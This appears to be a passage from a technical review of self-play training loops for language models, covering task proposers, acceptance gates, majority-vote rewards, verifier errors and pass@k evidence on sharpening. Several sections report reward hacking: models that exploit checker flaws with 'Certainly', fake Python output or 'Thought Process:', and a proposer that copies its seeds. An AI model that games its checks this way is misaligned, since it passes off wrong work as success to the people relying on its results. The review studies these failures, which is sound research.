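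Some tasks that look defective are still useful. Several of Absolute Zero's programs contained global variables that revealed the answer, but performance dropped when Zhao and colleagues removed those variables. They suggest that the solver still had to reason to reach the answer, and that the proposer may have learned poorly because it was rewarded for an altered version of the program it wrote.

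### Repetition across rounds

R-Zero's scores decline despite its repetition penalty. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the fifth iteration, the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score had fallen to 42.9, almost back to its level before training.

The repetition penalty fell during these iterations, which would suggest that the questions were becoming more varied. But Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with their three closest predecessors, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. They call this mismatch a "diversity illusion" and distinguish two forms.

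The *local* diversity illusion arises because the penalty compares questions only within a batch. A Challenger could write probability questions in one iteration, geometry questions in the next, and then the same probability questions again without losing any reward.

The *surface* diversity illusion arises because BLEU compares wording. One question might ask how many rabbits there are among 20 chickens and rabbits with 56 legs, and another how many cars there are among 20 cars and motorcycles with 56 wheels. The two share few words, but both reduce to x + y = 20 and 2x + 4y = 56, where y = 8 is the answer. A solver that can do one can do the other, so the second question is a recycled version of the first.

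R-Diverse adds a remedy for each. Against the local illusion, it stores every question that passes the difficulty filter and penalises new questions that resemble the stored ones:

½ · max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, average similarity − 0.25).

The first term discourages copies of any single question, and the second discourages questions from areas the Challenger has already covered heavily. A question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.25. Stored questions also make up 30% of the Solver's training set, so that it doesn't forget older skills as the topics shift.

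To avoid treating questions as different just because their wording differs, a separate coding model translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with generic names in place of rabbits and cars. Another model converts each program into a vector, and the similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The programs for the two questions above would be nearly identical.

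With both remedies, the average rose in all five iterations, to 52.6 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 56.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model reached only 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. The questions also became harder. The Solver from the first iteration answered 55% of that iteration's questions correctly but only 41% of those from the fifth. The final Solver answered 50.5% of the fifth iteration's questions correctly.

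This is good evidence that repetition contributed to R-Zero's decline. But GPT-4o still judged 53% of R-Diverse's questions to be duplicates at the end, and five iterations amount to just 75 solver updates, so the remedies may only postpone the decline. Their effect also depends on how similarity is measured. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded programs for differing in their text from earlier ones, they saw no significant change in performance.

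### Tasks aimed at earlier mistakes

A new task can differ from old ones without being useful. Wei and colleagues' system, DiagEvo, bases new tasks on the solver's own mistakes. A separate language model compares an attempt that disagrees with the majority answer with one that agrees, looking for the first step where their reasoning differs. DiagEvo stores a general description of the error's cause, and the proposer writes new questions that test for it.

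In one case, the solver was given log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3 and found x = 3 ± 2√3. Only the larger value is valid, because x must exceed 5. The system recorded that the solver had failed to check the domain. It then combined this error with one the solver had already overcome to create a question on a different topic that required both checks. Later, on √(x + 6) = x, the solver correctly rejected −2 and kept 3.

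DiagEvo raised the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics average to 72.3, compared with 67.8 for R-Zero on the same tests. A version without targeted questions reached 69.5, so the targeting accounts for 2.8 points of the difference. The average still peaked in the fifth round and fell to 71.4 by the seventh, while the untargeted version peaked in the third. Like R-Zero, the system relies on agreement among the solver's answers, so it can't confirm that an apparent error is real.

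### Training a copy of the solver

The most direct way to value a task is to train on it and see what happens. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of one model, a teacher (the proposer) and a student (the solver). The teacher writes a set of questions with answers, and the student trains on them for a few steps. The student then attempts a sample of hard problems from outside the loop, and the teacher's reward for the set X is

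accuracy after training on X − accuracy before.

The teacher receives only this number and has no access to the hard problems. When the rewards stay above a threshold, the trained student becomes the new starting point, so the teacher has to find questions that improve it further.

Sundaram and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using competition problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. They trained a new student on these hard problems plus the teacher's best questions, then gave it 32 attempts at each test problem. The share of problems it solved at least once was 9.3 percentage points higher on the MATH dataset and 4.2 points higher on HARP than with training on the hard problems alone. Some of these problems were not entirely out of reach, since the untrained model solved roughly 8% of the MATH ones when given 32 new attempts at each.

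The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself, so writing useful exercises seems to be a separate ability. Similarly, someone stuck on a difficult integral can still write exercises on the chain rule.

Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers with the usual difficulty reward, which favours questions the student gets right about half the time. These teachers lost about 70% of the original model's diversity, and some of their students collapsed. Yet 55% of these teachers' questions had correct answers, compared with 33% of SOAR's best questions. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a model stuck on hard problems, varied and coherent questions matter more than correct answers. The comparison doesn't isolate correctness, because the two sets of questions also differed in variety.

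SOAR's main drawback is the amount of compute it needs. *CompassPlay* reports results from a reimplementation, because no public code for SOAR existed. Each update of the proposer required 16 training runs and 17 evaluations, but produced only two to four distinct reward values for 256 questions. Twenty updates took 109 GPU-hours, and accuracy ended below its starting point. This single run departed from the original recipe in five ways, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well it works.

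*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes a test that takes less compute and doesn't update any weights. A teacher model breaks a hard problem into easier ones, and a student sees these with their solutions before trying the hard problem again. The method keeps the easier problems only if they raise at least one student's accuracy. This assumes that problems that help as worked examples will also help as training data.

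### Estimating the gain from gradients

CompassPlay estimates the benefit of training on a task without doing the training. Let L_ref(θ) be the loss of a solver with weights θ on solutions to a set of reference problems, where a lower loss means that the solver finds those solutions more probable. Let g be the gradient of its loss on a verified solution to the proposed task, and g_ref the gradient of L_ref. A small training step on the task changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size. The first-order Taylor expansion of the reference loss is

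L_ref(θ − ηg) = L_ref(θ) − η⟨g, g_ref⟩ + O(η²),

where ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching components. The reduction in the reference loss is therefore

L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η⟨g, g_ref⟩.

Practising the task should improve the solver's performance on the reference problems if the inner product is positive, and worsen it if the inner product is negative.

The inner product also grows with the length of g, so a task can score highly just because it produces large gradients. CompassPlay therefore uses the cosine as the reward:

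cos(g, g_ref) = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

In a model with just two weights and g_ref = (3, 4), a task with gradient (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as g_ref, so its cosine is 1, but its inner product is only 5. A task with gradient (10, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 and an inner product of 30. In a comparison with one run per version, the cosine version scored 2.3 points higher on coding and 3.0 points higher on mathematics over the last quarter of training, although the inner product version had led on mathematics for most of the run.

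The estimate covers a single small step, so it gives no credit to a task that becomes useful only after the solver has learned something else. It also uses the gradient for imitating a correct solution, but the solver trains by reinforcement learning.

The main test used Absolute Zero's coding loop with 32 reference problems from MATH. The proposer never saw these problems, and the solver didn't train on them. Averaged over three runs, CompassPlay beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding (58.4 against 56.9) and 2.7 on mathematics (50.4 against 47.7). The mathematics result is less certain because CompassPlay's scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across runs.

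Computing the gradients also makes each step about a third slower. When each method had 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. With 40 GPU-hours each, the difficulty reward led on both.

### A proposer that copied its reference

The second test adapted a theorem-proving system called Self-Guided Self-Play and used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The solver worked on 3,323 target theorems, and the proposer wrote new conjectures based on a "seed", a target theorem that the solver had already proved. The test had no outside collection of proofs, so it used the gradient of the solver's own proof of the seed as the reference.

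This let the proposer score well by copying the seed. A copy has almost the same proof, so its gradient points in almost the same direction and the cosine is close to 1. By iteration 75, 96% of eligible conjectures were near-copies of their seeds. An earlier check found that 77.5% were identical to the seed apart from names and spacing. With the difficulty reward, fewer than 1% were near-copies by iteration 40. The rule that the solver must sometimes fail didn't exclude copies, because a solver that has proved a theorem once can still fail on other attempts.

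The remedy was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor:

cos(g, g_ref) · (1 − J),

where J is the number of distinct tokens that the conjecture and the seed share, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy has J = 1 and earns nothing. With this factor, the share of near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to iteration 150.

The corrected method proved as many targets in 93 iterations as the difficulty reward did in 150, using 40% fewer GPU-hours (2,787 against 4,652). After 150 iterations, the totals were close: 2,031 targets with the corrected method and 2,010 with the difficulty reward, from one run each. The corrected method sped up learning, but these runs give little reason to think that it extended what the solver could eventually prove.

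Averaged over iterations 15 to 115, rewarding the proposer only for novelty led to 7.9 fewer proved targets than rewarding it for difficulty, while the combined reward led to 13.6 more. The version that copied its seeds still led to 3.1 more, perhaps because the solver also practised on the target theorems.

### Where the reference problems come from

These methods differ in how much they need from outside the loop:

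| Source | What guides the proposer | Problems from outside | Additional models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Solve rate | None | None |
| Li and colleagues | Agreement and difference from earlier tasks | None | One to write programs, one to compare them |
| Wei and colleagues | Agreement and the solver's past errors | None for training, 600 for tuning | One to diagnose errors |
| Sundaram and colleagues | Gain after training | Hard problems with answers | None |
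| *MagicBeanStalk* | Gain from worked examples | Problems with verified answers | Teachers |
| *CompassPlay*, coding | Gradient alignment | 32 problems with solutions | None |
| *CompassPlay*, Lean | Gradient alignment and novelty | Theorem statements | None |

*D²Evo* (2026) also uses outside problems. In every iteration, it selects real problems that are moderately difficult for the current solver and gives them to the proposer as examples. This is meant to keep the proposer from drifting towards trivial or unsolvable questions.

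The methods that use no outside problems can make tasks harder, more varied or better matched to past errors, but they have no independent measure of whether the solver is improving at anything else. Such a measure is easy to introduce without noticing, as DiagEvo shows. Its 600 labelled questions never appear in training, but Wei and colleagues used them to choose the settings and to decide which version of the solver to keep. Without those questions, they would not have known to stop at the fifth round.

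An outside reference set can guide the proposer, but a fixed set can stop being useful as the solver improves. SOAR rewards gains in accuracy, so its reward falls to zero once the student solves every reference problem. CompassPlay's cosine ignores the length of the reference gradient, so it would still rank tasks when the solver had almost nothing left to learn from the set, but the ranking might be mostly noise. In both cases, someone has to add harder problems. A loop can use its own solved tasks as the reference instead, as CompassPlay does in Lean, but this favours practice close to what the solver can already do.

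However, the reference problems don't always need solutions. SOAR needs only final answers, and in Lean a precise statement is enough, because the proof checker can verify a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. A list of open conjectures could therefore serve as a reference set for a solver that had surpassed the people who wrote the list, as long as the solver occasionally proved one.

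## Which generated tasks are accepted for training

The proposer's reward influences which tasks the proposer writes, the gate can reject some of them before training, and the solver's reward determines what the model learns from the rest. When self-play collapses, researchers have mostly tried to repair the reward, but *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gate matters more.

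### Seven combinations of gate and reward

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, for up to 700 steps in a loop that resembles Absolute Zero but uses only deduction tasks, in which the solver predicts a program's output. As in Absolute Zero, a gate accepts a proposed program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, the loop accepts every proposal in a readable format, including programs that crash.

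The solver has one of two rewards. A *grounded* reward compares its answer with the interpreter's output. Under a *self-consistency* reward, each of the solver's 16 attempts earns the fraction of attempts that have the same answer, without using the interpreter. If 12 attempts answer 7, each of those 12 earns 0.75, whether or not 7 is correct. The proposer again earns one minus the solve rate, which depends on either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer gives for its own program.

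Repeat runs used a small artificial language with 15 operators. For example, MAX(x, NEG(y)) gives 5 when x = 2 and y = −5. The base model had no earlier exposure to this language, and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer, so these runs show which effects depend on Python.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
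| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, Python accuracy rose to about 0.7 under every reward tested, even when neither role's reward used the correct output. With the gate off, accuracy fell almost to zero under all of them.

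Results in the small language are more mixed. The gains with the gate are modest, and each score has a standard error of about 0.04 because it comes from only 150 problems. Without the gate, the solver collapsed only under the self-consistency reward. A grounded solver stayed near its starting level, because an expression in this language can't have an ambiguous value.

A Python program that turns a set of words into a list may return them in a different order on each run. Without the gate, the pool filled with programs of this kind, and comparing the solver's answer with one recorded output became uninformative. This explains why a grounded solver would stop learning, but not why it would fall far below its untrained accuracy.

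### How agreement replaces correctness

The solver can get the maximum self-consistency reward by giving the same answer in all 16 attempts, but every advantage is then zero. Pu and colleagues call this a self-consistent attractor, a state that training moves towards and then doesn't leave.

Without the gate, the difference between the solver's self-consistency reward and its true accuracy rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver agreed with itself almost completely and was almost always wrong. With the gate, the difference stayed small.

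A program with no definite output has no correct answer for the solver to work out, so the solver can only learn to agree with itself. Once it had settled on a stock answer, these bad tasks earned higher rewards than clean ones and so had more influence.

Without the gate, the self-consistency solver in Python collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the interpreter than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They think a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, so the solver's attempts agree sooner. But in the gated runs, the solver trained only on clean programs and did not collapse. And in the small language, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher than the run without it, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. The faster collapse in Python may be real, but its cause is uncertain.

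### Majority votes as an answer key

Without an interpreter, a system can use a majority vote, as R-Zero does, or other internal signals such as the model's confidence. These signals work surprisingly well at first. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on human-written problems, with the majority vote among 32 answers as the label. On two of three problem sets, the model's best score on separate competition problems matched the best score from training with correct answers.

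One reason is that a wrong label often still produces correct rewards. Suppose that the right answer is 12 and the solver's ten attempts contain three 15s and seven other wrong answers. The label is 15 because it is the most common answer, so three attempts are wrongly rewarded, but the other seven correctly get no reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a case in which only 37% of majority labels were correct at the start of training but 92% of the rewards were.

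*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a second reason. Each update combines gradients from many questions, and a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels therefore do little harm if they push the weights in unrelated directions, because their effects cancel.

One experiment corrupted correct rewards in two ways and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the update from the correct rewards. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping 20% according to response length lowered it to 0.29, and flipping about 30% this way made it negative. Rewards from majority voting, 7.5% of which were wrong, gave a cosine of 0.997.

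This also explains how a vote can correct mistakes. Of 66 difficult test problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of training on other problems. But over the same 20 steps, training with correct answers raised the accuracy of the majority answer on a 500-problem test from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training with votes raised it to only 77.2%.

### Why majority votes fail in longer runs

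On Shafayat and colleagues' largest set, about 17,000 competition problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model ended up writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from science questions, in which a model was asked how to prepare a sucrose solution. The model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its attempts ended in 0.

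He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the underlying process as *sharpening*, which means raising the probability of answers the model already prefers. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If a round of training ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. This multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, an answer with a probability of 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. Whether the answer is correct appears nowhere in the formula. Real updates move only part of the way, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 100%.

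He and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. They then compared five internal rewards on a large problem set. All five helped at first and later did harm, in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetitive ones. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming, where confidence rewards helped early but later risked reinforcing wrong solutions.

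Over 600 steps, majority voting remained stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems but not on sets of 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that on a small set the model's answers to each problem soon agree, after which the updates almost stop. A constant supply of new problems, which a self-play loop is designed to provide, keeps rewarding the model for further agreement, and the simplest way to achieve that is to give every problem the same answer.

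These results also cast doubt on whether a gate is enough when the solver is rewarded for self-consistency. He et al. used only well-posed problems, which is what a gate would ensure, and their model still collapsed. Pu et al. ran their training for at most 700 steps, so the gate may only have delayed the collapse, although step counts from different set-ups aren't directly comparable.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided collapse by stopping early, by training on the easiest third of the problems, or by having the original model label every problem in advance. Labeling in advance is less promising for self-play because the questions get harder.

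### Errors in an outside verifier

An outside verifier can also be wrong. Tests may miss a bug, and an answer checker may reject "0.5" because the key says "1/2". Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what happens when such errors are random. Their result depends on Youden's index,

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted),

which is also the difference between the average reward for a correct answer and for a wrong one. If p is now the probability of a wrong answer, GRPO changes it at the rate

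dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if J is above zero and more common if it is below.

In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on programming problems for 1,410 steps, with errors added to the test results. The model's accuracy before training was 12.8%.

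| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect, and accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones. In theory, any run with a positive J should eventually match the accuracy of the error-free run, but these runs were too short to show this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for verifier errors on a different coding task. The best test score was 0.892 when 5% of verdicts of each kind were wrong and 0.869 when 30% were, with one run at each error rate.

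Real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly correct solutions, and accuracy levelled off below the normal result. When the word was "python", they wrote fake code with an invented output, such as −33.054 for this sum instead of 79.637. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

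The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A checker that initially made very few errors could still cause a total collapse, because training made the rare outputs that triggered those errors common. Language models acting as judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer.

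Some repeated errors are harmless because the model never learns to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) examined a widely used set of programming tests that accepts some wrong programs. These errors inflated the training reward but barely affected accuracy on other problems.

### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues also varied how strict their gate was. They admitted every valid program and a fraction ε, the leak rate, of those that had failed the check, and used the self-consistency reward for the solver. The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on both the leak rate and how many proposals fail. If half fail, a leak rate of 40% makes 29% of the admitted tasks bad.

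At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the validation problems hardly changed (0.668 compared with 0.674). Validation accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%. A broader average that included other kinds of coding problems was still slightly above its starting level at 40%, so monitoring only that average would have missed the collapse.

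The gate accepts every valid program and a fraction ε of invalid ones, so its Youden's index is 1 − ε, or 0.6 at the point of collapse. Pu and colleagues conclude that self-play tolerates much less error than Rad and colleagues' theory allows, because bad tasks influence what the proposer writes next. They may be right, but the comparison is loose because Rad and colleagues' index describes a verifier that grades answers. Here, the errors affected which tasks were accepted, and the solver was rewarded for agreement.

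### Checks for tasks without an interpreter

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) filters open-ended tasks such as summaries and plans. The proposer writes a task based on a Wikipedia article. The solver doesn't receive the article and must search for material. A frozen copy of the original model checks that the task names identifiable things and relates to the article, then writes a list of marking criteria. The task enters the training pool if the solver's average mark is between 20% and 80%. Without the quality checks, the proposer drifted to generic tasks unrelated to the article. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the checks raised its average over eight benchmarks from 24.4 to 34.8 in three iterations.

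The frozen judge can't drift with the solver, but it can still make consistent errors. A small number of more reliable checks may help. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that trains on a majority answer only if it can also prove that answer in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40, compared with 35.56 when trained on correct answers. In another study, providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully.

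Occasional accurate checks aren't always enough. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, improvement that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed when training switched to an accurate checker every tenth step, but preventing collapse required one every second step. Lean is also limited, because it verifies the formal statement but not whether that statement matches the original question.

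### Why learning stops even with a perfect gate

The most important result for recursive self-improvement is that the solver eventually stopped improving even when training didn't collapse. Pu and colleagues describe three phases in the run with the gate on and both rewards grounded. For the first 160 steps, the proposer contributed new problems and the solver improved quickly. From step 160 to step 440, the solver improved more slowly, mainly by practising on problems already in the pool. After step 440, it didn't improve further.

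By the end of the leak experiment's run with a perfect gate, only about 0.7% of proposals were entering the pool, or roughly one new task from the 128 (8 × 16) proposals at each step. Pu and colleagues attribute the low rate to a further requirement that a task match the solver's current ability. Crashes did not account for most of the failures at that stage.

There is no sign that loosening the gate helps, which suggests it was not too strict. Every leak rate above zero gave a lower final accuracy, and the share of proposals entering the pool stayed flat until the leak was large enough to cause collapse. Pu and colleagues also tried a perfect gate for 150 steps followed by a 5% leak, in case the bad tasks had done their damage early. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 without the leak. The size of that drop is hard to interpret, since a 5% leak from the beginning had barely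 lowered accuracy.

A sound gate prevents collapse because it ensures that every task has a definite answer that a solver can be rewarded for finding. Expansion also requires tasks whose answers depend on a computation the solver doesn't yet have, and the gate doesn't test for that. The identity function passes, as does a table look-up with new numbers. Because a gate can only remove proposals, it can't supply a new computation when none of the 128 proposals in a step contains one. Loosening the gate adds programs that crash or give varying outputs, which are no more useful. A gate that also rejected recycled tasks would spare the solver some pointless practice but leave fewer tasks to train on.

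Results from SCOPE also suggest that the supply of tasks matters. When Kwan and colleagues froze the proposer and kept training the solver, improvement did not last beyond the first iteration.

Pu and colleagues call their result a proposer-capacity ceiling, but the experiment doesn't fully establish that the proposer was the cause. The 4-billion-parameter solver might have stopped improving at about the same accuracy even with better tasks. Adding outside problems at step 440 and checking whether the solver starts to improve again could test this. Pu and colleagues recommend adding outside tasks periodically but did not test it.

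## Whether training on accepted solutions extends what the solver can reach

Even with varied tasks and an accurate verifier, a solver might stop improving because it trains on its own correct solutions, which may only make it more reliable at things it could already do. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning only sharpens a model in this way or whether long or well-designed training adds abilities the base model lacked. If training only sharpens, a self-play loop stops improving the solver once it reliably finds everything its base model could find occasionally.

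### Solutions that never turn up

The case for sharpening starts from the update rule. For a question x, GRPO samples G attempts y₁, …, y_G and moves the weights in the direction

Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x),

where π(yᵢ | x) is the solver's probability of writing attempt yᵢ and Aᵢ is that attempt's advantage. The sum contains only attempts that the solver actually wrote, so a correct solution that it never samples can't earn a reward. A model's *support* is the set of responses it can produce. According to this argument, training moves probability around within the support but can't extend it.

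Taken literally, this rules out very little. A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so its support contains every response of finite length. In practice, a correct solution has to be likely enough to turn up during training. If the solver gets a question right 0.2% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct solution 98% of the time.

The argument also applies to one question at a time, but the solver uses the same weights for every question. Training on one question can therefore make a solution to another more likely, even if the solver has never written that solution. Wilson and colleagues saw transfer of this general kind when some majority answers became correct after training on other problems. Only experiments can determine how far this transfer extends.

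### Pass@k curves

Most of these experiments compare a base model with its trained version using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Since nobody knows p, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and average over every possible choice of k attempts:

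1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 4 correct answers among 256 attempts, the estimate is 1.6% for one attempt and about 23% for 16.

Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at large k measures how many problems are within reach. Suppose a base model solves the easier half of a test 20% of the time and the harder half 2% of the time. Training raises the easier half to 90% and lowers the harder half to zero:

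| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The curves for the original and trained models cross at the ninth attempt. The trained model is more reliable, but it solves fewer distinct problems than the original when both can try many times. It may still be able to solve the problems it missed, since a solution with a success rate of one in 100,000 would probably not appear in 256 attempts. If the trained model instead solved more problems over many attempts, its solutions might still not be new, because training may have only raised the success rate of an existing solution from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

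### The opening positions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning outperformed their base models at one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

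To check whether the base model scored well at large k through lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, a math competition, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

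Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time stayed within the base model's abilities, while distillation could add to them. With all six algorithms they tried, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so sharpening was far from finished.

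The other position comes from ProRL (2025), which trains for longer, on a wider range of tasks, and periodically resets the reference model used to limit how far the solver drifts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended what models could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly puzzles with letters arranged in a grid. The paper's own controlled experiment also produced a strategy that the base model had not found in 128 attempts. The two positions may partly reflect different tasks, since a base model has probably seen far more competition mathematics than letter puzzles.

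### How training loses rare solutions

Verma's (2026) practitioner's handbook, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a run that seems to support the sharpening view. Over 200 training steps, Qwen3-14B's pass@1 on mathematics problems rose by 2.1 points, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. None of the problems that the base model had failed became solvable, so Verma cancelled a longer run.

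The test had only 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 means the solver solved 19 problems instead of 20. A solver that gets a problem right once in 64 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 64, so the loss of one problem could easily be chance. Verma calls the result decisive only for that set-up and notes that the experiment didn't test ProRL's recipe.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a clearer case of sharpening. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 grade-school problems after training that it had got wrong before, when it always chose its most likely next token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts. But another run in the paper seemed to level off at 30.0% accuracy until 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate raised it to 40.8%, so a plateau doesn't always mean that the model has nothing left to learn.

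*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) examines which problems a model can no longer solve after training. Three training runs on olympiad-level mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 slipped from 69.1% to 68.3%. The drop was much larger on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves between roughly 0.2% and 10% of the time. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, pass@256 on the boundary problems fell by 39 points.

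Zhou's explanation is that correct solutions to these problems rarely appear in groups of eight attempts, so training seldom reinforces them. Meanwhile, updates from other questions keep changing the shared weights, which can make a rare solution even less likely before it is ever rewarded.

Zhou tested a remedy in which the frozen base model attempts each question eight times before the solver trains on it. If at least one attempt succeeds, training proceeds as usual. Otherwise, the update ignores the rewards and penalises the solver for moving away from the base model on that question. This raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, and eliminated the loss on boundary problems. The solver still could not solve problems beyond the base model's reach, so the remedy preserves rare solutions but does not add new ones.

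### Entropy collapse

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution measures how undecided it is:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy because it makes rewarded attempts more likely. *Entropy collapse* occurs when the entropy falls so far that the solver's attempts at a question become nearly identical.

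Nearly identical attempts are usually all correct or all wrong, so their advantages are zero and the solver learns nothing from the question. Suppose a problem needs an unusual method that the solver tries 10% of the time. The probability that at least one of eight attempts uses it is 57%. If training on other problems lowers the 10% to 0.1%, that probability drops to 0.8%. In Absolute Zero, this loss of diversity would also deprive the proposer of reward, because fewer tasks would have mixed results.

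On Zhou's boundary problems, ordinary training left 19% of the base model's entropy, while training with the penalty left 71%. Zhou also tried other remedies, with one run each. A reward for high entropy raised pass@256 from 68.4% to 70.8% but lowered pass@1 from 25.0% to 22.9%. Stopping after 300 steps instead of 1,000 gave the same pass@1 and a pass@256 of 70.2%, so the last 700 steps apparently reduced variety without making the model more reliable.

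Low entropy doesn't explain the whole loss, however. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. Raising the temperature can't do much for a solution whose probability is already close to zero.

Falling entropy can also be a good sign. Verma describes a run in which entropy fell very low while accuracy on held-out problems kept rising, as one would expect when a solver settles on correct methods. Stopping that run because of its low entropy would have lost the later gains in accuracy.

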